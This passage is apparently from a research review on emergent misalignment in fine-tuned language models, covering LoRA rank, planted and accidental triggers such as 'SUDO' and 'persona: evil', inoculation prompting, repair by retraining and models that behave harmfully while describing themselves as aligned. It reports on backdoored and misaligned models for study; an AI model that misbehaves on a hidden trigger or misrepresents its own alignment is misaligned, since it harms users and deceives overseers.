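They suggest that a rank-1 addition has too little room for a detailed rule about code. Training therefore reduces its error by using a direction the model already has, which makes insecure code somewhat more likely but also causes broad misbehaviour. A larger addition has room for a dedicated rule. The misalignment column fits this explanation well, but the insecure-code column fits it only loosely, because the rank-1 and rank-32 models wrote insecure code equally often. The effect of rank may also be limited to the largest model, since misalignment in the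 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 stayed at or below about 2% at every rank.

More capacity doesn't always confine what a model learns to the training task. Full fine-tuning on bad medical advice made about 22% of the 32B model's answers misaligned, compared with about 1% for good medical advice. Drake and Eberstadt attribute this to how close the task is to broad misalignment. In their account, a model that gives reckless health advice is already close to one that gives reckless advice in general, while a model that writes insecure code is further away.

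To test the idea, they measured how much a small step along the misalignment direction would change each fully fine-tuned model's error on its own training data. A large change means the direction still matters to how the model fits the data.

| Training data | Size of slope | Misaligned after full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 0.004 | 0.1% |
| Extreme sports | 0.106 | 6.4% |
| Risky financial advice | 0.130 | 13.9% |
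| Bad medical advice | 0.150 | 21.7% |

The two columns rank the datasets in the same order. Openly harmful training text is a much weaker predictor of misalignment, since the sports data scored highest for harm but caused the least misalignment of the three kinds of advice. However, two unrelated rankings of four items would agree completely by chance one time in 24, and each misalignment rate is an average over only two models, one base and one chat, each trained once. GPT-4o is also a difficult case, because Wang and colleagues made it broadly misaligned by full fine-tuning on insecure code. Drake and Eberstadt reply that code may lie closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o, but they can't measure this.

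The fully fine-tuned Qwen model is close to a pure conditional policy because it writes worse code but otherwise behaves much as before. So bad training data can change a model's behaviour without acting through a character. The medical fine-tune is harder to interpret because its misbehaviour on general questions could come from one internal state or from one broad detector that responds whenever a user seems to want advice.

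### Why training tends to find the broad solution

Soligo, Turner and colleagues examine this preference in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (2026). They argue that general misalignment requires a smaller change to a model's weights than misalignment in one field only, and that the general solution is also more stable. A penalty for drifting from the original model's outputs suppresses broad misalignment, but the misalignment becomes broad after a little more training without the penalty.

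A small linear model shows why the broad solution can be the easier one. Suppose every request has a general feature of strength 3, such as "someone wants help", and medical requests also have a medical feature of strength 1. The projection on the misalignment direction is

u = 3a + b for medical requests, and u = 3a for travel requests

where a and b are weights that start at 0. Training on bad medical advice pushes u to 4 on medical requests. The narrow solution is a = 0 and b = 4, which leaves u at 0 for travel. But training nudges each weight in proportion to the strength of its feature, so a grows three times as fast as b, and training stops at a = 1.2 and b = 0.4. Then u is 3.6 for travel, well above the threshold of 2 used in the earlier examples. The sum of the squared weights is 1.6, compared with 16 for the narrow solution.

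The medical data contain no travel questions, so nothing in them corrects the spread to travel. The spread does not require a character, because the weight a could either control how malicious the assistant is or be part of a simple rule about requests for help.

Adding good answers to travel questions to the training data forces u to be 0 for travel, so training has to reach the narrow solution. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2025) tested a similar approach with bad data on code, law, medicine and security. The best method mixed in ordinary conversations whose answers were assigned much higher probability by an aligned model than by misaligned models. It prevented broad misalignment on general questions and still let the model learn the narrow bad behaviour. A penalty for drifting from the original model also prevented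 broad misalignment, but it blocked the narrow behaviour too.

Changing the training schedule alone has been less successful. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice while varying how the learning rate rose and fell. They looked for pairs of runs in which one model fitted the financial data better than the other and was also better aligned elsewhere, which would suggest it had found a narrower solution. The differences were small and shrank as they sampled more answers. They used only LoRA and ran this test on one dataset, so these schedules may have missed a narrower solution. Nadaf reports that even the first step of fine-tuning is linked to broad misalignment, which makes it less likely that models learn the narrow lesson first and generalise it later.

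Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned all of a model's weights on insecure code, with a penalty on the distance from the original weights. Under a strong penalty, the model stopped learning the task, and the rate of insecure code fell from 9.9% to zero. Misaligned answers rose only from 1 to 9 in 800. This appears to conflict with the argument that small weight changes favour the broad solution, since a strong penalty should then have produced broad misalignment. But because the model wasn't learning the task, the experiment can't show which solution training would have favoured.

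### Planting a trigger

Researchers can also train a model to misbehave only when a trigger is present. Su and colleagues did this with 1,000 training examples for each of their three characters. In 500 of them, a trigger such as "SUDO" or "persona: evil" came before the user's question, and the answer was in character. The other 500 paired the same questions with good answers and no trigger. The fine-tuned models showed the trained trait strongly when the trigger was present and hardly at all when it was absent. A trigger for one trait did not bring out the other two, so it did more than weaken the model's safety training.

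The projection on the evil direction followed the same pattern, staying near its baseline until the trigger appeared. This is equally consistent with a character behind a gate, u(x) = z · s(x), and a single conditional policy, u(x) = w · d(x). Both s(x) and d(x) are 1 with the trigger and 0 without it, so the two equations give the same value for every prompt if z = w. They differ only in that z stands for a character, which would affect everything the model does while the trigger is present, and w stands for a policy, which might affect only the kind of answer in the training data. Since the training data pair the trigger directly with malicious answers, a model can fit them by learning the policy alone.

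The evidence is also correlational. Su and colleagues averaged the activations over the model's answers, and malicious text will probably produce activations that project strongly on an evil direction, whatever caused the model to write it. Measuring the projection at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins, would avoid this problem. Ablating the direction while the trigger is present would show whether the triggered behaviour depends on it. The "persona: evil" trigger has a further weakness that "SUDO" does not, because it names the trait and an ordinary model might take it as an instruction.

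The good examples in this experiment teach the model when to stop misbehaving. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) left them out, so every training example contained harmful advice. Every training prompt also ended with an instruction to answer between start and end tags. Saxena then asked the standard general questions with and without that instruction. The table gives the range of results across a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma model.

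| Training data | Misaligned without the instruction | Misaligned with the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice | 0.0 to 1.0% | 12.2 to 22.8% |
| Extreme sports | 1.3 to 2.5% | 8.8 to 26.3% |
| Risky financial advice | 6.3 to 16.3% | 21.3 to 40.0% |

So a model can learn to confine its misbehaviour to a trigger without seeing a single good answer during fine-tuning. The linear model shows how. Give the instruction a feature of strength 4, present in every training prompt, with its own weight c. Training now has to reach

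3a + b + 4c = 4

and it stops at about a = 0.46, b = 0.15 and c = 0.62. For a travel question, u is 1.4 without the instruction and 3.8 with it. The instruction takes most of the credit for the bad answers because it is a strong feature that is always there, and too little is left over for the model to misbehave without it. The same tendency that spread misbehaviour from medicine to travel now keeps it behind a trigger.

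Confinement was weakest for financial advice. Saxena suggests that ideas such as risk and investment are part of so much general knowledge that they are hard to separate from it. This explanation is a guess, and health comes up in general conversation at least as often as investment.

Rewording the tag instruction roughly halved misalignment in the Qwen model, from 21.8% to 11.2% with one rewording and 10.0% with another. In a separate test, Saxena trained a model to begin its answers with "it looks like a duck". The model gave misaligned answers 17.5% of the time with that phrase and 23.8% of the time with "it quacks like a duck". Saxena concludes that the models respond to the meaning of a trigger and not its exact wording. The models don't need the exact wording, but the reworded triggers still mention the tags or a duck, so a rule based on a few key words would produce similar results.

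### Triggers that nobody planted

A trigger can also arise by accident. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were for fish and contained a poisonous ingredient. The rest were harmless and contained no fish. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave some when the same questions had a maritime setting. Its answers were misaligned 8.7% of the time for a user bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time for one who wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry. None of these questions asks for a recipe, so the model had learned something broader than poisoning fish dishes, though it had also tied the misbehaviour to fish and the sea.

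They found the same thing with a mixture of insecure code and good conversation. On standard questions, GPT-4o stayed below 0.4% misaligned even when 90% of the training data was insecure code. With a system prompt that asked for answers formatted as a Python string, the rates were much higher:

| Share of insecure code | Standard questions | Same questions in Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
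| 90% | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |

The share of insecure code had little effect on either rate. Mixing in good conversation seems mainly to have changed where the model misbehaves. The same happens in the linear model, where good answers on general topics push a towards 0 but don't stop the weights on the other features from growing. This also casts some doubt on the defence proposed by Kaczér and colleagues, which adds good data. A model that behaves well on general questions after such training may still misbehave on prompts that resemble the bad examples.

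The teaching control from the original insecure-code experiment, in which users ask for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, has a similar weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and asked the standard questions with a note that the user was preparing material for a class. On average, 7.1% of answers were misaligned, while models trained on secure code stayed near zero. So the stated purpose had partly confined the misalignment to prompts with a similar context instead of preventing it. For GPT-4o the rate was only 0.3%, so the original conclusion about that model still looks sound.

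Developers sometimes use a deliberate version of this, called inoculation prompting. They give every training example an instruction to produce the bad behaviour, or one that makes it acceptable, then omit it when they use the model. This can work very well on standard tests. When Drake and Eberstadt presented the insecure code as a legitimate security exercise, the misalignment rate of their LoRA fine-tune fell from 4.75% to zero, and its activations hardly moved along the misalignment direction.

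But Dubiński and colleagues could still elicit misaligned behaviour after inoculation. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the inoculation prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". The model later gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described it as a direct, honest assistant. The original GPT-4.1 and models trained on secure code did not give misaligned answers with the honest-assistant prompt.

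Models with the hidden Hitler persona were inoculated with the instruction to "adopt an unexpected character" when role-playing. Most then almost never gave Hitler as their name without a system prompt, even when the formatting cue was present. Repeating the inoculation instruction brought the rate to nearly 100%, compared with 31% without inoculation. An instruction never to adopt unexpected characters also brought the persona back in some models. Results varied between training runs, and a similar instruction, to be funny when role-playing, produced rates from 0% to 90%.

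These triggers seem to activate something more like a character than a narrow rule, because the effects reach topics far from the training data. But a single internal state doesn't explain all the results. As Dubiński and colleagues increased the share of insecure code, average misalignment with the Python prompt rose steadily, but on some questions, such as one that offers the model a single wish, it peaked at an intermediate share and then fell. They trained six models at each of the key shares and the confidence intervals did not overlap, so this was not random variation. If one state set the level of malice, and more malice always meant more misaligned answers, misalignment should have risen on every question. A defender of the single-state view could reply that a stronger character may answer some questions in a way that the judge no longer counts as misaligned.

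### What makes a prompt work as a trigger

The words alone do not readily explain why an "honest assistant" prompt should activate behaviour learned under an "evil assistant" prompt. Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, looked for an explanation in the models' activations. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and 14B on five sets of bad advice, using the evil-assistant prompt as inoculation, and then tested a wide range of system prompts. The 7B model gave 1.2% misaligned answers with no system prompt and 48.1% with the inoculation prompt, and other prompts fell in between.

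For each system prompt, they recorded the activation just before the model began to answer and calculated its cosine similarity with the average activation over the inoculated training examples. They then calculated the Spearman correlation between this similarity and misalignment, which measures how well the two rankings agree, from 1 (identical) through 0 (unrelated) to −1 (reversed). For comparison, they also used a separate text model to measure how similar each system prompt was in meaning to the inoculation prompt.

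| Behaviour and model | Correlation with activation similarity | Correlation with text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Writing in capitals, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Writing in capitals, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

A prompt therefore tends to work as a trigger if it puts the model in a state like the one it was in during training. The correlations are probably somewhat too high, since Kwon and colleagues chose the layer where activation similarity predicted best. They also note that the result doesn't prove similarity causes the behaviour to return.

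The rows on capital letters matter most for the argument about character, because a habit of writing in capitals can be explained without a hidden character. In that experiment, the models learned to write in capitals and the inoculation prompt told them to do so. The habit came back under the same conditions as the misalignment did. Dependence on the training context is therefore a general feature of what these models learn in fine-tuning, and finding it in a misaligned fine-tune is not evidence for or against a persona.

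### Misbehaviour that fades with distance

The same dependence appears without any trigger or inoculation. Li and colleagues tested whether the original model's activations could predict which questions a misaligned fine-tune would answer badly. They took 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer, and ran them through the original model along with the prompts from the fine-tuning data. The distance of a test prompt x from the training data is

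distance = 1 − cos(h(x), m)

where h(x) is the activation at the end of the prompt and m is the average activation over the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model scored the answers for harmfulness from 0 to 100.

Fine-tuned models gave less harmful answers to prompts further from the training data. The Spearman correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. It was only −0.07 for the original models, so the distant prompts were not simply harder to answer harmfully.

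These correlations describe averages, because Li and colleagues sorted the prompts by distance, put them into groups of up to 20 and compared the groups' average scores. Suppose two prompts near the training data score 0 and 60, and two distant ones score 0 and 40. The averages are 30 and 20, as the theory predicts, but the distant prompt that scored 40 received a more harmful answer than the near prompt that scored 0. Distance is therefore a good guide to which kinds of prompt are risky, but a poorer guide to how harmful any single answer will be. Li and colleagues also report the layer with the best correlation for each model, although the pattern appears at many layers.

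For the three advice datasets, prompts near the training data also tended to be more open-ended. This further complicates the result, because a request for an opinion leaves more room for malice than a request for a translation. For insecure code, closeness to the training data had no strong link with open-endedness, so open-endedness can't explain the whole pattern.

Zhang and colleagues used a model's activations on each question before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variation in alignment scores afterwards. The rest presumably depends on chance and on the training data, since models trained on different data had trouble with different questions.

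### Prompted villains and a reply

Li and colleagues used the same measure of distance when they compared fine-tuned models with prompted villains to argue against a general evil persona. They had not selected the prompts in this test for inviting harmful answers. The table gives the correlation between distance and harmfulness for four models, either fine-tuned on insecure code or prompted to be evil.

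| Model | Fine-tuned on insecure code | Evil system prompt | Eight evil examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | −0.86 | −0.08 | +0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | −0.64 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | −0.65 | −0.66 | +0.77 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.84 | +0.69 | +0.72 |

All four fine-tuned models were less harmful on prompts further from the insecure-code training data, while the prompted models followed no consistent pattern. With the evil system prompt, Olmo's harmfulness fell with distance as much as it did after fine-tuning, even though the prompted model had no insecure-code training to generalise from. So a negative correlation doesn't by itself show that a model learned its behaviour from nearby data. The strong positive correlations for prompted Gemma are unexplained, but they suggest that distance is linked to other properties of a prompt that affect how easily a villain can answer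 it.

Small changes to a prompt can matter as much as its subject. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions, which hardly changes their meaning. Harmfulness scores for versions of the same question spanned 51 to 74 points on average, depending on the model. Some of that spread is chance, because each score is an average of 30 answers. Distance from the training data barely predicted which versions were worse (correlations of −0.06 to −0.12), while a direction fitted to earlier harmfulness scores predicted this much better (0.53 to 0.75). The misbehaviour therefore varies with details of the context unrelated to the topic, which is hard to reconcile with a steady disposition.

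Defenders of a unified character can reply that a character may be expressed more in familiar settings, just as a person with a bad temper may lose it more often at home than at work. The model learned its character in one kind of conversation, so it would naturally express it most in similar ones. On this view, the character stays the same, and both the fading with distance and the accidental triggers are changes in how strongly it is expressed.

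The reply is reasonable, but if a unified character can be expressed to any degree in any context, the hypothesis no longer predicts where a model will misbehave. It still predicts what should happen when something changes the character. In the equation u(x) = z · s(x), s(x) stands for familiarity and z for the character. If retraining halves z, u should halve on every prompt. If the model has separate rules and retraining halves only the one that covers familiar prompts, the other rules should not change. The table shows both cases, starting from z = 4.

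| Prompt | s(x) | u before retraining | u after z halves | u after only the rule for familiar prompts halves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Less familiar | 0.75 | 3 | 1.5 | 3 |
| Unfamiliar | 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

The distance results can't distinguish between the two explanations, because they describe each fine-tune at the end of training, when both explanations predict the same distances.

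## Whether domains change together and the model stays in character

Further training can distinguish between explanations that predict the same behaviour in a finished model. If one internal state sets a model's behaviour in every domain, retraining it in one domain should change its behaviour in the others too. But the same would happen if the model had separate policies that shared a threshold, and retraining moved that threshold. If the model has a unified persona, we would also expect its behaviour in one situation to be somewhat consistent with what it does, or says about itself, in another.

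### Repairing a model with health advice

Wang and colleagues took a GPT-4o model that had become misaligned after training on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained it further on either secure code or correct health advice. After 35 steps of four examples each, its misalignment score was 0.1% with secure code and 0.5% with health advice. So about 140 examples of health advice, a field unrelated to code, removed nearly all the misalignment that the main test could detect.

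On a broader set of tests, every kind of misbehaviour became rarer, but some kinds were still above their original level after 180 steps of repair. The model repaired with health advice wrote more insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Wang and colleagues suggest that training in the original domain reverses what the model learned, while training in another domain mainly suppresses its spread.

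Fully separate rules for each topic can't easily explain why fine-tuning on health advice changed the model's answers about power or money. A single internal state can explain this, but so can a higher threshold shared across topics, or one broad detector for requests for help. Recording the toxic persona feature's activation during the repair would help distinguish a higher threshold from the other two explanations.

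The remaining insecure code is a problem for the strictest version of the unified-character explanation. If malice alone produced the vulnerabilities, removing it should have removed them. A simple alternative is that the model learned a broad tendency u and a separate coding habit k, and writes insecure code when u + k exceeds 2. Say u is 4 and k is 3. Training on secure code lowers both. Training on health advice can lower u to 0 and make the model's prose safe, but k stays at 3, which is still enough to produce insecure code.

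Benign conversation didn't fully repair the GPT-4o model that Dubiński and colleagues tested either. With a coding prompt, the model was still substantially misaligned on two of the eight standard questions.

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports a larger test of repair. The researchers combined three domains (medicine, finance and sports) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarisation). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad answers from one of the 12 combinations, then on good answers from each combination in turn. Most of the good datasets brought misalignment close to zero on 240 prompts covering 29 topics, whichever task had caused it. The original misalignment had spread less evenly, as it was usually highest on the task used in training and varied more between tasks than between domains.

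A single state z whose expression depends on context, u(x) = z · s(x), predicts both patterns. Bad data raises z, and s(x) makes the effect stronger on some tasks than others. Good data lowers z to 0, which makes every task safe. But these models had extensive safety training before their fine-tuning on bad data, and a little good data may restore the effects of that training. The researchers suggest this explanation for a similar asymmetry in another of their experiments.

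### Does the repair depend on surface features?

*An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that repairing a misaligned model can appear to work better than it does. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then on safe answers to the same questions, then on the risky advice again. Misalignment fell sharply within about 40 safe examples. It stayed low during the second round of risky advice, so the repair appeared to have made the model immune to bad data.

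But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When Rao and colleagues repeated the experiment with safe answers of similar length, the model became misaligned again in the third phase. In their abstract, they make the stronger claim that rapid repair itself largely disappeared, but the experiment more clearly supports the claim about immunity. Nadaf makes the same point in reply, and argues that matching the lengths removes an apparent immunity, not the misalignment.

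The experiment used financial data in every phase, so it doesn't directly test whether health advice can repair a model trained on code, but it shows that such a test needs better controls. Correct health advice differs from insecure code in length, format and subject as well as in intent. Training on neutral text that matches the advice in length and style would show how much of the repair depends on the advice being good. If neutral text worked just as well, the repair would be weak evidence about the model's character.

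Rao and colleagues also tracked how the direction of the LoRA weights changed between checkpoints. Sudden turns did not reliably coincide with changes in behaviour, which is evidence against using such turns as a sign of a new character. This analysis did not test activation directions.

### Bad data in several domains

Nadaf tested joint change in the other direction, by training a model on bad advice in one domain and measuring the effect in another. For each prompt, he compared the probabilities that the model assigned to a prepared misaligned answer and a prepared aligned answer:

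margin = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

The margin is measured in nats, and each additional nat multiplies the ratio of the two probabilities by about 2.7. Training on bad financial advice raised the margin on medical prompts by 51 nats, while training on bad medical advice raised the margin on financial prompts by 11.

These figures sound larger than they are because the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities. On Nadaf's main set of prompts, the original model's average margin was −79 nats, so a rise of 51 nats would still leave the aligned answer far more probable. The result also covers only one pair of domains, and any mechanism the two share could produce it.

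Nadaf then kept the amount of bad data fixed at about 230,000 tokens and spread it across medicine, finance, sports and code. He also trained a separate LoRA adapter on each domain's share of the data and added the four together. Training on the four domains together raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128.2 nats, 12.6 more than the 115.6 from adding the separate adapters.

The extra effect reverses when aligned answers are included. Their log-probability also rose, by 83.9 nats in the model trained on the mixture and 62.1 in the merged model. On the full margin, the mixture therefore comes out behind:

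(128.2 − 83.9) − (115.6 − 62.1) = −9.2

A mixture of good data over the same four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 115.2 nats, so most of the rise under the bad mixture doesn't come from harmful content. The bad mixture still exceeds the good one by 13.0 nats on misaligned answers and by 6.3 on the full margin. But the judged answers don't clearly support the claim that more domains cause more misalignment. The four-domain model was misaligned 26.9% of the time and the single-domain models 15.4% on average, a difference that could be due to chance. A mixture of only two domains, code and finance, reached 41.0%.

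Nadaf interprets the extra effect as inference about an author, since someone who gives bad advice in four fields is probably bad in general. The earlier linear model also predicts a small effect, using a simple rule about requests for help and no representation of an author. In that model, every request has a general feature of strength 3 and a domain feature of strength 1, and training on medicine alone gives u = 3.6 for travel. With four domains, each domain feature appears in only a quarter of the examples, so its weight grows a quarter as fast. The general weight ends up 12 times as large as each domain weight, and u for travel rises to 3.9.

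Behaviour can spread between contexts even when the training data isn't bad. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports fine-tuning Qwen and Llama models on behaviour that was appropriate in its own context, then testing them where the same behaviour was inappropriate. Misaligned answers rose from at most 3.4% to 29–51% on gender equality, and from at most 2.4% to 12–31% on privacy. A bad character is a poor explanation for these results, because nothing in the training data was evidence of one.

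### Well-learned tasks spread more

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* also describes an experiment that doesn't involve character. The researchers trained a small model from scratch on artificial sequences, with five domains and six tasks. Every task had two valid answers. In one task, for example, the model could reproduce either the last or the first item in a sequence. The researchers arbitrarily called one answer aligned and the other misaligned. They first trained the model to give the aligned answer in every domain, then trained it to give the misaligned answer in just one.

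The new answer spread to other domains, and it spread further for tasks the model had originally learned well. Better-learned tasks might also be easier to change in the trained domain, which would leave more misalignment to spread. When the researchers divided the spread by the change in the trained domain, the link between original learning and spread was weaker but still present. With only six tasks, its exact strength is uncertain.

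The researchers suggest that a well-learned task relies on the same computation in every domain, so changing it in one domain changes it in the others. A poorly learned task may rely on something closer to a separate rule for each domain. If this is right, domains can change together without any common disposition. A shared computation explains the spread from medical advice to financial advice better than the spread from code to questions about ruling the world. In a second artificial dataset, misalignment spread much less between different tasks, even when the domains were similar.

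The timing of misalignment also suggests that models learn more than one thing. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models mastered writing insecure code before they became broadly misaligned, and that only 2 of 12 open models became misaligned consistently across repeated runs. If one state controlled both behaviours, we might expect them to appear together, although they could appear in sequence if insecure code had a lower threshold. Nadaf found that the first training step already favours misaligned answers. This is compatible with broad misalignment appearing later, since probabilities can shift well before the model's answers change.

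### Harmful behaviour and self-description

If fine-tuning gives a model a new character, its account of itself might change along with its behaviour. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, tested this on three sizes of GPT-4.1. They fine-tuned the models on 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 examples of insecure code, then realigned them with correct answers or secure code. At each stage, they measured how harmful the models' answers were, which options the models said they preferred in hypothetical situations, and how the models rated themselves. All scores run from 0 to 1, and higher is worse.

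| Average over the three trivia models | After wrong answers | After repair |
|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of the worst of ten answers | 0.71 | 0.43 |
| Stated intentions | 0.92 | 0.09 |
| Self-assessment | 0.62 | 0.14 |

All three measures rose and fell together, but harmfulness recovered much less than the other two. Most of the gap comes from the two smaller models, which described themselves as harmless again while still giving harmful answers. In the largest model, by contrast, harmfulness fell from 0.80 to 0.18.

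Across 15 original, misaligned and repaired models, the correlations between the three measures were 0.79 to 0.90. Vaugrante and colleagues take this as a sign of one underlying alignment state. But any two quantities that rise after bad training and fall after repair will be correlated in such a sample, even if training changes them separately. The smaller repaired models are more informative because their measures diverge.

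Weckauff and colleagues found a sharper split. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct with LoRA on six datasets and asked each model 350 questions designed to draw out stereotypes, dangerous advice and similar answers. They also showed each model 150 pairs of descriptions, each pair covering an aligned and a misaligned AI system, and asked which system it resembled more.

| Training data | Questions with a harmful answer in ten attempts | Chose the misaligned description |
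|---|---|---|
| Risky financial advice, extreme sports, bad medical advice | 87–93% | 96–100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Bad security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Bad legal advice | 92% | 0% |

Weckauff and colleagues say that the models in the first row have a "coherent persona" because their self-descriptions match their behaviour. They call the other three "inverted-persona" models. The security model was at least as harmful as any of the coherent ones, so a lack of misalignment can't explain why it described itself as aligned. Llama-3.1-70B showed the same division, though less clearly. Its medical fine-tune chose the misaligned description 76% of the time, and its legal fine-tune chose it 14% of the time.

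In another task, each model saw one of its own answers beside an alternative and had to pick the one it would be more likely to give. The financial model picked its own answer 99% of the time when that answer was very harmful. The insecure-code model did so only 14% of the time, but it picked its own harmless answers 97% of the time. One answer in each pair was always harmful and the other harmless, so a model could get these results by choosing the answer that fits its self-description, without recognising its own writing. The task confirms that the two groups describe themselves differently, but it is not independent evidence of self-knowledge.

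The inverted models rated themselves somewhat worse than the original Qwen model did, at 0.28 to 0.41 compared with 0.04. Training GPT-4.1 on insecure code also affected its self-assessment less than training it on wrong trivia answers did. In both studies, then, self-description depended on the training data, although their main conclusions differ.

Weckauff and colleagues suggest that some datasets strengthen the traits behind harmful behaviour without strengthening those that affect self-description. Alternatively, an inverted model could have a single deceptive character that calls itself aligned to hide its intentions. Training on insecure code might well teach such a character, since the training answers contain undisclosed flaws. However, these models answered many of the 350 questions in openly harmful ways, which would be odd for a character trying to hide its intentions.

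Weckauff and colleagues computed a direction in each model's activations that separates its harmful answers from its harmless ones. The medical model's direction had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.72 with those of the legal and security models, about as high as some of the similarities among the three coherent models. Yet the medical and legal models describe themselves in opposite ways, a difference that comparing their harm directions alone would miss.

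Within each model, the harm direction was nearly perpendicular to a second direction, which separates answers where the model rates itself as misaligned from answers where it rates itself as aligned. Weckauff and colleagues take this as preliminary evidence that models represent harm and their own alignment separately. Some of the separation may come from the tasks, because one direction comes from answers to open questions and the other from ratings and forced choices. The two directions were also nearly perpendicular in the coherent models, so this doesn't explain why only some models are inverted.

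### Playing other characters after harmful fine-tuning

A misaligned model may also become worse at maintaining characters in general. Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, call this "persona-model collapse", a deterioration of the mechanisms a model uses to represent different characters and keep them apart. They asked models to play 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants, and to rate 30 statements about morality from 0 to 5. Each character rated each statement ten times. They compared the original versions of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models with versions fine-tuned on secure or insecure code.

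Fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code made its ratings more extreme and less stable. The share of ratings that were 0 or 5 rose from 19% before fine-tuning to 48% after secure code and 73% after insecure code. Costa and Vicente measure stability as 1 divided by the average standard deviation of a character's repeated ratings, so a 75% fall in stability corresponds to a fourfold rise in that standard deviation. Stability fell by an average of 75% after insecure code and 60% after secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning of any kind.

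The secure-code and insecure-code versions of GPT-4o differed more clearly in how far their repeated ratings varied. After fine-tuning on secure code, ratings that varied usually did so by a single point. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the highest and lowest ratings were at least four points apart for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and statement, compared with 2 after secure code and none before fine-tuning. A general loss of ability doesn't explain this result, because GPT-4o still followed a simple instruction to look up numbers in a table without error, and none of the four models lost a detectable amount of general knowledge.

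After fine-tuning, the characters' average ratings were 70% further apart on average. This is partly because the ratings became more extreme, but the averages should have moved closer together if fine-tuning had installed a single villainous persona that answered in every role.

Costa and Vicente also looked for collapse in the activations of Qwen3-235B as it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. They used the participation ratio, which estimates how many directions the differences between characters effectively occupy. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the variances along perpendicular directions, then

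participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

The ratio is lower when the variance is spread less evenly. Variances of 4 and 4 give 64/32 = 2, while variances of 7 and 1 give 64/50 = 1.28. Moving every character the same distance towards a villain leaves the ratio unchanged, so a fall means the differences between the characters have changed. In the last layer, the ratio fell 10.5% from its value in the original model after fine-tuning on insecure code, about 7 percentage points more than after fine-tuning on secure code. Averaged over all 94 layers, however, the two fine-tunes differed by only half a percentage point.

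This evidence is weaker than the questionnaire results. It comes from one model with one training run per dataset, and that model's coherence score on ordinary questions fell from 99 to 46 after training on secure code and to 51 after training on insecure code. GPT-4o stayed coherent and so gives better evidence of collapse, but Costa and Vicente could not inspect its activations.

They also gave the moral questionnaire to the models without assigning a role. Most of the insecure-code models still rated care and fairness highly, and they rated authority, loyalty and purity higher than before. When the original models played eight toxic characters, they rated care and fairness low, so the insecure-code models did not answer like any of these characters. This fits the finding that insecure code changes what a model does more than how it describes itself.

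### How much consistency a character needs

A person can cheat customers while sincerely believing he is honest, and we don't usually conclude that he has two characters. An inverted model could likewise have one character and understand itself poorly, so the mismatch alone doesn't refute a unified character.

We can reasonably require, though, that knowing a model's character in one situation improves predictions about another. Across the six Qwen fine-tunes, harmful behaviour did not predict how a model described itself, because the most harmful model called itself aligned. The training dataset predicted self-description much better.

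Random and systematic inconsistency also need different explanations. All of Weckauff and colleagues' fine-tunes gave a harmful answer to more questions when they had ten attempts at each than when they had one, so the same model often gives both harmful and harmless answers to the same question. A single state can produce this if u is close to the threshold and the random choice of tokens pushes it to either side. A single state can't so easily explain a model that is reliably harmful in its advice but reliably aligned in its self-description. That pattern requires at least one more variable, v, which affects what the model says about itself.

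A unified character could still control both u and v. If so, changing the character should change both. Weckauff and colleagues tried something close to this by training models to claim consciousness before training them on bad advice. Compared with models trained only on bad advice, these models rated themselves as more misaligned but gave harmful answers at almost the same rate.
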